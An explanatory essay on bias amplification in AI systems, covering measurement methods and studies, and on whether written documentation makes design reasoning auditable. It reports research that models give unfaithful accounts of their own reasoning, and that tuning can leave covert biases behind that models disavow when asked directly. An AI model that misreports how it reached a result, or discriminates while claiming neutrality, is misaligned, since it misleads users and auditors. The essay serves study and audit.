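# Whether AI systems amplify human bias, and whether written documentation makes their reasoning auditable

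## What the claim and the proposal say

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems shortlist job applicants, score borrowers, filter abusive comments and answer medical questions. Almost all of them learn from material that people produced, such as past decisions, labels, ratings and ordinary writing, and people judge unevenly. A bias is a systematic difference that the task does not justify in how a system or a person treats groups or options. For example, a lender is biased if it turns down equally solvent applicants because of their district, but not if it turns down applicants because they have no income.

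The claim is that an AI system amplifies the subjective judgements that went into it, so that a mild human bias becomes a strong one. A proposal often accompanies it: developers should write down why they built a system as they did, and which published research supports those choices, on the grounds that a written record makes the system's reasoning auditable. Some supporters want to make this compulsory. The Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, says in its CLeAR Documentation Framework that nobody should create, use or sell a dataset, model or AI system without documentation, partly to help auditors and partly to make developers reflect on their own choices.

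Both ideas took their present shape within about three years. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in Science in 2017, showed that statistics about which words appear near each other can alone contain familiar human associations about race and gender. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed something similar for trained models. Fact sheets for whole AI systems followed in 2019, according to the literature review *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024).

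### How a model gets its rules

To build a filter for abusive comments, for example, a developer might collect a hundred thousand comments and pay people to label each one as abusive or harmless. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, which start more or less random. A training program feeds in a comment, compares the formula's output with the label, and shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough of these shifts, the formula's output matches the labels most of the time, and the developer stops adjusting the values and starts using the filter.

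Nobody writes a rule such as "this word is abusive unless a friend uses it". Whatever rule the filter follows is spread across its numerical values. The training program also had only the marks people gave the comments, with no separate record of which comments really were abusive. If those people were harsher on one dialect than on another, a model that copies their harshness scores better in training than one that does not.

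A language model's training begins in much the same way, except that the text supplies the labels. The model learns to predict the next word of a passage, which is hidden from it. In preference training, which follows, people compare answers and pick the ones they like better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The finished system therefore reflects at least two layers of human judgement, from the people who wrote the text and the people who compared the answers.

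Developers cannot simply read the strategies that a model acquires in training. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". This is the main reason people thought of asking for documents about the design, since with a hand-written program they could ask for the program itself.

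### Copying, enlarging and inventing

People use "amplify" loosely for three outcomes. A model may reproduce a bias at roughly the same strength, enlarge it, or form a bias that was not there before. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) draw much the same distinction in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, writing that training datasets and loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training) can "induce, propagate, or magnify statistical biases".

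The word-statistics study is the classic case of reproduction. Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, which times in milliseconds how quickly people pair words. Most people pair "rose" with "love" faster than with "filth". Caliskan and her co-authors looked for the same pattern in text. They used GloVe, a program from Stanford that had processed 840 billion words of web text and turned each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For a given word, they took its average closeness to one set of words, such as pleasant ones, and subtracted its average closeness to the opposite set. They then compared the results for two groups of words. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, and European American names more than African American names. Women's names were closer to words like "parents" and "wedding", and men's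 names to words like "professional" and "salary".

The study is strong evidence that ordinary text carries these associations and that a standard method detects them. It is not evidence that the method amplifies them, because a gap in people's response times, measured in milliseconds, can't be compared in size with a gap in closeness between lists of numbers. Some of the associations are also not clearly biases. Princeton University's *Biased bots*, a plain-language account of the study, points out that some match the actual distribution of jobs. For example, 77 percent of American computer programmers were men at the time.

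The same account hints at how copying a bias can amplify it. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". At the time, Google Translate rendered the Turkish for "o is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the matching sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". If a program has to pick one pronoun and always picks the likelier one, even a mild association in its training text can produce the same pronoun every time.

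A model can pick up a new bias from a coincidence in its training data. Suppose that most of the successful applications in a firm's records happened to use one university's CV template. No recruiter cared about the template, but a model trained on those records may come to favour it, and so favour people who went to that university. The strongest form of the claim includes new biases like this one. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) assert that models exaggerate bias relative to their training data, exaggerate it relative to people, and add biases of their own. Each of these three claims needs a different kind of evidence.

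Whether a bias is "larger" depends on the baseline it is compared with, and changing the baseline can reverse the answer. In an invented example, a firm receives applications from town and country candidates who are assumed to be equally qualified, so any gap in their results is bias. The firm trains a screening model on its old hiring records and runs it on a new batch of applications. It also gives the same batch to its current recruiters and to the keyword filter it used until last year.

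| Who or what did the shortlisting | Town candidates shortlisted | Country candidates shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hiring records (the training data) | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| The model | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Present recruiters | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| The old keyword filter | 30% | 14% | 16 points |

The model amplifies the bias in its training data from six points to ten. It is slightly less biased than the recruiters and clearly less biased than the filter. Depending on the comparison, a critic could truthfully report that the AI made the firm's historical bias worse, or the vendor could truthfully report that it reduced bias.

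The right baseline depends on who is asking. An engineer checking whether training went wrong needs to compare the model with its data. The firm deciding whether to keep the model needs to compare it with the recruiters or the filter. A rejected country candidate may fairly object that neither comparison matters much, since the correct gap was zero. A model can be unacceptably biased even if it doesn't amplify bias. Real cases are harder to judge because we can't assume that the candidates are equally good, and the task may justify part of any gap.

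### Four things called reasoning

The proposal is that written documentation makes a system's reasoning auditable, but "reasoning" can mean the model's computation, the model's own account of that computation, the developer's reasons for the design, or a pattern that an observer has inferred from the model's behaviour. These can differ even for a single output.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did. Researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found parallel pathways, one that roughly estimates the total and another that works out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one. This explanation was not faithful, meaning that it did not report the factors that produced the output. Nothing in this suggests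 deceit. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

Many language models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the answer and can then justify the answer to the user. These two accounts may differ. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) presents evidence that, for moral verdicts, the justification does not necessarily use the same arguments as the trace.

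The developer's reasons are a separate matter. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) illustrates them with a hypothetical lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default reliably, though nobody can see why, and the model also disadvantages Black applicants, some of whom sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness. She can honestly answer only that "the data says so". She could make up a story, perhaps that people with poor credit have friends with poor credit, but she would know it was a guess. She does know why her team used the data. The team's records might show that they tested the model with and without the data, and that including it reduced the disadvantage to Black applicants. Or they might show that more intuitive features worked equally well but were far too costly to measure.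 A court could weigh either reason, but could not find it by inspecting the model.

Researchers can infer patterns from behaviour without anyone's cooperation. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with close to 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with traditionally European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview offer. The researchers found this without learning what any employer was thinking. The same method works on a model, and a tester can send it as many altered résumés as they like. The results show that a name makes a difference, but they don't explain how.

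A developer's rationale, however honest and thorough, records only the developer's reasons, not the model's computation. In the lending case, the file could show that the team had a respectable motive for using social media data, but not which posts lowered a particular applicant's score or whether the model treats two similar applicants alike.

Selbst and Barocas would answer that the developer's reasons are the most valuable part. They distinguish inscrutable models, which people can inspect without understanding, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can understand without knowing why they should hold. Revealing the computation addresses only inscrutability. An observer who sees a strange rule that demonstrably works must still use intuition to decide whether it is acceptable, and intuition is least reliable for the patterns that make machine learning worth using. Selbst and Barocas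 would therefore ask what the developers were trying to achieve, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and then judge the answers against law and policy.

The argument is persuasive about justification but less helpful on the claim about bias, since a team can have excellent reasons for its choices and still ship a model that does something the team did not intend. Selbst and Barocas describe written documentation as a complement to explanations of a model's internals, and concede that some models will "defy intuition and resist normative clarity" even when fully documented.

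The terminology is also confusing. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses "rationale" to mean text that the model generates to justify its own action. It argues that accountability has always rested on the explanation an actor gives in public, never on unobservable inner processes, so even a rationale written after the fact is evidence of the model's priorities. This is reasonable up to a point, but the evidence is about the model's account of its action. It does not show what the developer intended, and it may not match the computation.

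### What "auditable" asks of a document

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. They distinguish it from transparency (whether information is available) and explainability (whether people can understand it). An opaque model can be auditable if its developer kept good logs and lets an independent examiner use them. A developer can also publish a great deal without giving an examiner anything they can evaluate.

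A written document is auditable if an outsider could check its claims and discover if they are false. "We took great care to ensure fairness" fails this test because no discovery could contradict it. "Removing postcodes cut the gap between the two groups from nine points to four on last year's applications" passes because someone with the model and the applications could find out if it is wrong.

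For this proposal, a rationale is a developer's written account of the reasons for a design choice, the alternatives rejected, and the evidence relied on. Its literature review covers the published evidence for and against the choice. One advantage of the review over the rest of the rationale is that its evidence is already public, so a sceptic can look up the cited studies and search for any left out.

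Arnold and colleagues state which database they searched, which terms they used, and how many studies remained after each stage. The search found 48 studies, and they excluded 21 at the first screening, which should leave 27, but they report that 32 remained after the next stage. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a misprint or a step they did not describe, and their conclusions seem to depend little on it. But readers could not have found it if Arnold and colleagues had written only that they had reviewed the relevant literature.

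A model card, by contrast, mostly describes the model. Mitchell and colleagues intended it as a one- or two-page record to accompany a released model, covering its intended use, data, limits and test results for different groups of people. (The much longer reports that AI laboratories publish are called system cards.) Mitchell and colleagues do ask developers to explain their choice of performance measures, and Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, want the equivalent document for datasets to explain the rationales behind the data. But a model card can be entirely accurate and give almost no reasons for the design, so anyone checking for a rationale needs to look for it separately.

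Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot support well-founded trust in the most capable systems. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result, and some of the missing detail is confidential for good reason. They want independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public material. The sentence about postcodes, for example, is precise and could be false, but only someone with access to the model and last year's applications can check it.

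## How to measure whether a model amplifies the bias in its data

Anyone with access to a model and its training data can check whether the model enlarges the bias in them. The idea is to measure the same association twice, once in the labels that people assigned and once in the labels that the model assigns, and then subtract. In practice this takes five steps:

1. Choose the groups and the task. The groups might be women and men. The task is whatever the model predicts, such as whether the person in a photograph is painting.
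2. In the labelled data, compute how often the label goes with each group.
3. Run the model on similar photographs that it did not see in training, and compute the same figures from its predictions.
4. Subtract the data's figures from the model's. Count the result as positive if the model pushed the association further in the direction it already leaned.
5. Train the model several more times from different random starting values, and report how much the result varies.

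The photographs in the two counts need to be alike, because if the new batch contained more women painting than the training data did, even a perfectly accurate model would seem to amplify bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the model's predictions with the true labels of the same test photographs.

### The 2017 measure

Most later work builds on a measure from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers used two collections of photographs, imSitu and MS-COCO. imSitu has labels for the activity in each photograph and for who is doing it. MS-COCO has labels for objects, and the researchers took people's gender from the captions. For each activity or object, they computed the share of its photographs in which the person was a man.

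In the training photographs, 33 percent of the people cooking were men, but in the model's predictions only 16 percent were. The women's share rose from 67 to 84 percent. To measure amplification across all labels, Zhao and colleagues took the majority gender in the training photographs for each label, subtracted its share in the training data from its share in the predictions, and averaged the differences. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects.

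Amplification varied a lot between activities. Fewer than half showed any, but it averaged 7.2 points among those where one gender already made up more than 70 percent. For "serving", the men's share fell from 40 percent to 12 percent.

Training for accuracy alone can cause this kind of amplification. Suppose a model must label the cook as a man or a woman in a hundred kitchen photographs that are too blurry to tell, and two thirds of the cooks in its training data were women. If it answers "woman" every time, it will be right about 67 times. If it answers "woman" at random two thirds of the time, which would preserve the proportion in the data, it will be right only about 56 times. Training rewards the first policy. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier trained purely for accuracy on lopsided data can end up always predicting the more common label.

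Their remedy adjusts the trained model's predictions as a batch, without changing the model itself, so that the gender ratio for each activity stays within five percentage points of the ratio in the training data. On the test photographs, this cut amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three flaws in the measure itself.

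The 2017 measure tracks only groups that hold more than an even share of a label. Wang and Russakovsky imagine three groups, in which 40 of 50 people, 10 of 50 and 20 of 30 have a label. A model labels the first group correctly, removes the label from everyone in the second and gives it to everyone in the third. This plainly exaggerates the pattern, but the measure scores it zero because it tracks only the first group, which still makes up 40 of the 70 people with the label.

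It also doesn't account for how common each group is overall. Men make up 71 percent of the people in MS-COCO but appear in only 56 percent of the photographs with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. Under the measure, however, an oven counts as a male object because 56 percent is over half. The model lowered the men's share by another ten points, which exaggerated the link between ovens and women, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

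Finally, the measure doesn't show which prediction is at fault. Among photographs with keyboards, the men's share rose from 70 percent in the data to 83 percent in the predictions. The presence of a man might have made the model more likely to predict a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard might have made it more likely to predict a man. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two effects, they found that the model detected keyboards less often in men's photographs than it should have, but labelled 78 percent of the people with keyboards as men when the true figure was 70 percent. A developer trying to reduce the amplification would therefore have needed to work on the gender predictions rather than the keyboard detector.

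### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives two separate scores, one for the group's influence on the predicted task and one for the task's influence on the predicted group. The first is usually the one of interest, since many systems have no reason to predict anyone's gender. For each pair of a group *a* and a task *t*, it starts from the difference

Δ = P(model predicts *t*, given group *a*) − P(*t* is true, given group *a*)

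where P is a proportion between 0 and 1. The sign of Δ then depends on which way the data lean. If the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(*a* and *t*) is greater than P(*a*) × P(*t*), Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise the sign flips. The score is the average over all pairs:

amplification = sum of the signed Δs ÷ (number of groups × number of tasks)

For the other direction, the formula swaps the places of group and task inside Δ.

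Their example is a dataset of 80 photographs, in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. The table shows how three possible models would score.

| | Women labelled as painting | Men labelled as painting | Gap in rates | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 50 points | – |
| Model A | 34 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 70 points | +0.10 |
| Model B | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 50 points | 0 |
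| Model C | 26 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 30 points | −0.10 |

For Model A, the women's rate rises from 0.75 to 0.85, so Δ is +0.10. Women and painting go together in the data more often than chance would predict, so Δ keeps its sign. The men's rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15, so Δ is −0.10. Men and painting go together less often than chance would predict, so the sign flips to give +0.10. The average of the two is +0.10. With two groups and one task, the score is always half the change in the gap between the two rates. Some studies report the whole change, so scores from different studies may not be directly comparable.

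Model B scores zero even though the 50-point gap remains. That is fine if the women in these photographs really were painting more often. But if the labels stood for past hiring decisions, a score of zero would mean only that the model was as biased as the people who made those decisions. A test that compares the groups' rates directly, such as the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring, would still flag the model. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model is accurate, since it could label the right number of women as painting but pick the wrong women.

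The formula can also miss bias that a model introduces into balanced data. Suppose that 20 of the 40 women and 20 of the 40 men are painting, and the model predicts 24 and 16. The model has created a 20-point gap, but because the data lean neither way, the formula flips the signs of both changes and they cancel to zero. Tokas (2024), in *DPA*, makes the related criticism that some measures based on counting how often groups and labels occur together fail on balanced datasets. Tokas proposes testing how well one can predict the label from the group, or the group from the label, and whether this is easier with the model's outputs than with the original labels. That test is a better starting point for an auditor worried about new biases, though they could also simply report the gaps.

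Separating the two directions makes a practical difference. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in photographs, partly and then completely, and trained models on each version. Amplification nearly doubled by the 2017 measure, from 0.010 to 0.019. The directional scores showed that the influence of gender on the predicted objects fell from about zero to slightly below it, while the influence of objects on the predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049. With the people hidden, the model was predicting their gender from their surroundings. If the application doesn't need a gender label, the developer can avoid this problem by not predicting one.

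### Thresholds and repeated runs

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model of Zhao and colleagues labelled 75.6 percent of the people in MS-COCO as men when only 71.2 percent were. They adjusted only the threshold, until the overall percentage was correct, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The original remedy, which was far more elaborate, had reduced it only to 0.021.

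Since the network and its scores stayed the same, nearly all of that average must have come from the last step, where scores become labels. The model predicted "man" too often, and because 87 percent of the objects already leaned male, this pushed almost every object further in the male direction. The model had not, on average, learned exaggerated links between men and particular objects. Anyone who used the model with its default threshold still got amplified bias, but the problem was easy to fix and was weak evidence that training itself magnifies stereotypes. The reanalysis covered only objects, not activities such as cooking, and an average of 0.001 can still include large errors for individual objects that cancel each other out.

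Iofinova and colleagues found similar underprediction in models that label photographs of celebrities. A model trained only to recognise oval faces labelled about half as many faces oval as there were, while a model trained on forty features at once labelled 84 percent as many. The single-feature model also amplified the association between oval faces and gender more (0.15 against 0.04). An auditor who finds amplification should therefore check early whether the model predicts each label about as often as it occurs.

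Repeated training runs matter because models that are equally accurate can differ in bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three common network designs five times each on celebrity photographs. The designs ranked consistently by accuracy, but their ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to tell which was the least biased. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave results without error bars. If a developer has only one finished model, an auditor can at least recompute the amplification score on many random resamples of the test data.

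Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured amplification more carefully in *BRIDGE the Gap*. They used human raters' marks to train models to mark short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, then compared how often English learners and other students got the top mark. Over ten training runs on each of five questions, the models widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3 to 9 percent of the gap already in the human marks. (These figures measure the whole change in the gap; the directional formula would give half as much.) The effect was small but statistically significant on all five questions, and on some questions the variation between runs was nearly as large as the effect.

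### When models amplify and when they dampen

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied what makes amplification larger or smaller. They couldn't adjust the amount of gender bias in real photographs, so they made artificial groups. They took standard collections of small images, divided the classes at random into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, but they could control how well it predicted whether an image was positive or negative. At one setting, for example, they inverted 20 percent of the positive images and 80 percent of the negative ones, so a model could score fairly well by checking only whether an image was inverted. They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's formula and averaged over at least 20 models.

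The models did not amplify bias when the data had none, and could not when the data was completely biased. At levels in between, they consistently amplified it, and did so more strongly as the bias in the data grew, until that bias was close to its maximum. On the harder image collection, where a model could not always tell if an image was inverted, the models slightly dampened the bias when the data was completely biased.

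Hall and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the model from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's values small. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate setting. They suggest that a small model relies on inversion because it can't learn much else, whereas a very large one learns to recognise the objects and then also uses inversion to become more confident. The regularisation setting with the best accuracy did not give the least amplification, so a developer may have to trade a little accuracy for less amplification, or the reverse.

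Amplification was highest with intermediate amounts of training data. Larger training sets reduced it, probably because the model could learn the objects properly. Very small ones also reduced it, but only because the models memorised accidental details of a few images and had not picked up the bias.

Amplification also changed a great deal during training. It was strongest near the start, when models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but did badly on those that didn't. It fell as they learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly towards the end. A developer who stops training early to save money could end up with a more biased model than one who continues.

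Hall and colleagues suspected that these results depended on inversion being easier to see than the objects. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the objects formed the groups. The models then dampened the bias early in training, although this effect largely disappeared later. For a more direct test, they overlaid two images, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group was hard to make out, the models dampened the bias. As the group image became more prominent than the class image, amplification rose and eventually became positive.

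Amplification might appear in one system and not another because training favors whatever reduces a model's errors fastest. When a model can easily detect group membership but has trouble detecting what it is supposed to predict, group membership becomes a shortcut. Iofinova and colleagues' models of celebrity photographs may be an example. The features with the highest amplification included "wearing necktie", which is often impossible to see because the photographs are cropped to the face, and "pointy nose", which even human raters seem to find hard to judge.

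The study's main weakness is that its setup is artificial. It covers image classification with two classes and two groups, and inversion is a much clearer signal than anything that marks out a social group. In practice, finding out how easily a model can recognise group membership may also require a developer to build a model that predicts people's sex or ethnicity, which they may have good reasons not to do.

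*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a model which predicts rearrest is more biased than its training data, and that we should expect the same of most decision-making models whose target is a biased substitute for what they are meant to predict. Its explanation is that a model trained for accuracy will learn that traits associated with being Black predict rearrest. This explains well why a model would reproduce the bias in arrest records. Amplifying that bias requires an additional factor, such as a badly placed threshold or a group that is easier to detect than the risk itself, and Hall and colleagues' dampening results suggest that such a factor will not always be present.

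Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but they did not regard this as good news. At every realistic threshold, the tool wrongly classed people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. The labels came from arrest records, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so matching the labels is not the right goal.

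### The dispute over image generators

Choosing a baseline is harder for an image generator because it has no correct answer to match. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public dataset of billions of captioned web images. They prompted it for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using four plain prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and had a classifier label each face as male or female. They then looked up training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. For each occupation, they calculated how far the percentage of women was from 50 in the generated images and in the training images, then subtracted the training figure from the generated one.

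At first the amplification looked large, averaging 12.57 percentage points. For example, women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images but 10 percent of those in the images the model generated.

But people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics and only 30 percent of male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, so the fair comparison was with captions that didn't mention it either. In the training images with such captions, only about 10 percent of the engineers were women. Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. A caption with the word "president" might be about the head of a local business association, whereas the model responded to the word alone with images of a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed these differences step by step.

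| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always follows them, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points, which seems to me the fairer comparison with the original 12.57. With both restrictions in place, amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts but not for the other two, and it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

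Whether Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in its data depends on what is being measured. It did amplify bias from the perspective of a user who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten from a collection that contained one in four. But most of the effect disappears when measuring whether training itself exaggerates bias, because the model was largely copying a habit of the people who wrote the captions. These two problems need different remedies. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts people use, which would not fix a fault in the training method.

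Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators that take no prompt, on celebrity faces and on clothes. The frequency of clear-cut features, such as hats and glasses, differed between the generated images and the data by less than one percentage point on average. For features that are a matter of degree, such as smiling or looking young, the difference was 3 to 5 points. They traced this larger difference to the classifier that labelled the images. Many faces sit close to the line between "smiling" and "not smiling", so a slight change in the images moves a lot of them across it. An auditor can therefore mistake the classifier's behaviour for the generator's. The measure also counts shifts in either direction, so these figures are not all amplification.

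In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained model fixed and varied the settings used to generate images. The image generators they studied start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the user can choose the number of steps and how closely the image must follow the prompt. On test datasets with a known bias, the same model reduced the bias at low settings and amplified it at high ones. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the share of men between 94.9 and 98.7 percent. A claim that a generator amplifies bias is therefore incomplete without the generator's settings, just as a claim about a classifier is incomplete without its threshold.

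### Applying the method to language models

The choice of baseline also matters for language models. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations and pronouns, then compared the same outputs with several baselines. The score for occupation's influence on pronoun choice was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics. Only the Wikipedia score bears on whether the model amplified bias in its training data, and Wikipedia was only part of that data.

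Amplification might also occur during preference training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on the same set of human comparisons. It measures how strongly certain superficial features of an answer correlate with being preferred, both in a sample of 2,500 of those comparisons and in the reward models' choices. The paper raises the possibility that a modest correlation in the data can become a strong preference in the model. This is plausible, and comparing the data with the model's choices is the right sort of test. But the researchers tested the reward models on answers they had altered to contain each feature, and altered answers may differ from the training examples in the way that Seshadri's prompts differed from captions.

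Marin-Llobet and colleagues are more confident that language models exaggerate the bias in their data, and reject the common reply that the models merely mirror it. The image research gives them only qualified support, since the effect shrank or reversed depending on the threshold, the captions and the settings. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how language models change during training, describes the link between data and behaviour as an open problem. A developer who wants a certain proportion of women in the outputs cannot rely on putting the same proportion in the training data, and no known training method gives the desired result. Each stage of training might amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and the paper reports a lack of studies that track these proportions through every stage.

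A developer can measure one association at a time. They would need to search the training text for sentences that resemble the test prompts, count how often the association appears in them, and keep the prompts and sampling settings fixed while they measure the model. Outsiders usually can't do this, because few developers release the training text of their largest models.

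## Are language models more biased than people?

When researchers don't have a model's training text, most compare the model with people instead. They give it a task that people have also done, such as choosing between job applicants or resolving a moral dilemma, and check which shows the larger bias. This works even if nobody knows where the bias came from. A Stanford University (2025) account of research on résumés written with ChatGPT describes the exact source of the bias as nearly impossible to find.

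Comparing a model with people can give a different answer from comparing it with its training data, as it did for the town and country applicants. A model might reproduce the bias in its training text without adding to it and still be more biased than the recruiter it replaces, if much of that text came from angry forums and old books.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare bias fairly, models and people need to answer the same question in the same words. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Models can also favour an option because of its position, so a tester should present each pair of options in both orders.

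Refusals also make it harder to compare models with people. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Sonnet, one of the Claude models, the exact wording, options and rating scales from earlier studies of people. If a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they asked it again to choose one of the options. This makes its answers comparable with people's, although an ordinary user might have stopped at the refusal.

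Comparing a model's bias with people's requires data from people who did the same task. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT analysis of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same job candidate got different salary advice depending on gender. This establishes a bias, but we would need human advisers' answers to the same question to know whether it is greater than people's.

Researchers also need to test several models and report how large the differences are. With tens of thousands of prompts, even a gap of less than half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

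*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting all of these conditions. The researchers had 18 models answer as a described person would, using 406 questions drawn mostly from large surveys of people's values. They then compared the models' answers with the real ones. The models leaned towards kinder and more socially approved answers. On a scale where 0.5 means no lean, they averaged 0.527 overall and 0.569 on questions about avoiding harm. This bias would mislead a researcher who used the models in place of survey respondents, though it isn't a prejudice against any group.

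### The case that models are worse

In a July 2026 commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that bias in language models is covert, exceeds human bias, grows with each generation of models, and spreads to the people who use them. They say the bias is covert partly because preference training and similar tuning teach a model to give the unbiased answer when someone asks about a group directly, but leave the biased association in place to influence its decisions. They compare this to people who reject prejudice but still act on it.

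Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five studies to support their claim that models are more biased than both their training data and people. The studies cover dialect, faces, cognitive dissonance, moral choices and image generators. In the dialect study, models judged speakers based on the same content in African American English and Standard American English. Several models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death. The paper describes the stereotypes behind these judgements as "more negative than anything contemporary humans willingly say".

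This is alarming, but it compares what models do when nobody mentions race with what people openly admit, and people hide their prejudices too. A fair test would have people judge the same passages without knowing that the test was about race.

### Models that disavow bias

There is better evidence that models' bias can be covert. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time. They then gave eight models two indirect tests, using 33,600 prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. PNAS published the work in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

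The first test adapts the Implicit Association Test. The model gets a list of words and two names or group labels, and must write one of the two beside each word. The score is

bias = share of group A's words that fit the stereotype + share of group B's words that fit the stereotype − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In a typical response, GPT-4 put "girl" beside seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, five of them sciences. That gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it had to divide pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

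In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each a role. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Each test found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker in decisions than in word lists. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one conversation, a one-unit increase in the word-list score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

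The study shows that a model can pass the usual tests for bias and still discriminate, but not that the model is more biased than people. Bai and colleagues say that people link "black" with negative words less consistently than GPT-4 did, but they caution against comparing the scores directly because the human test is timed and theirs is not. The caution seems right, since nobody gave people the same word lists. GPT-4's perfect score also came from the words "black" and "white", which have good and bad connotations unrelated to race. The bias was weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones.

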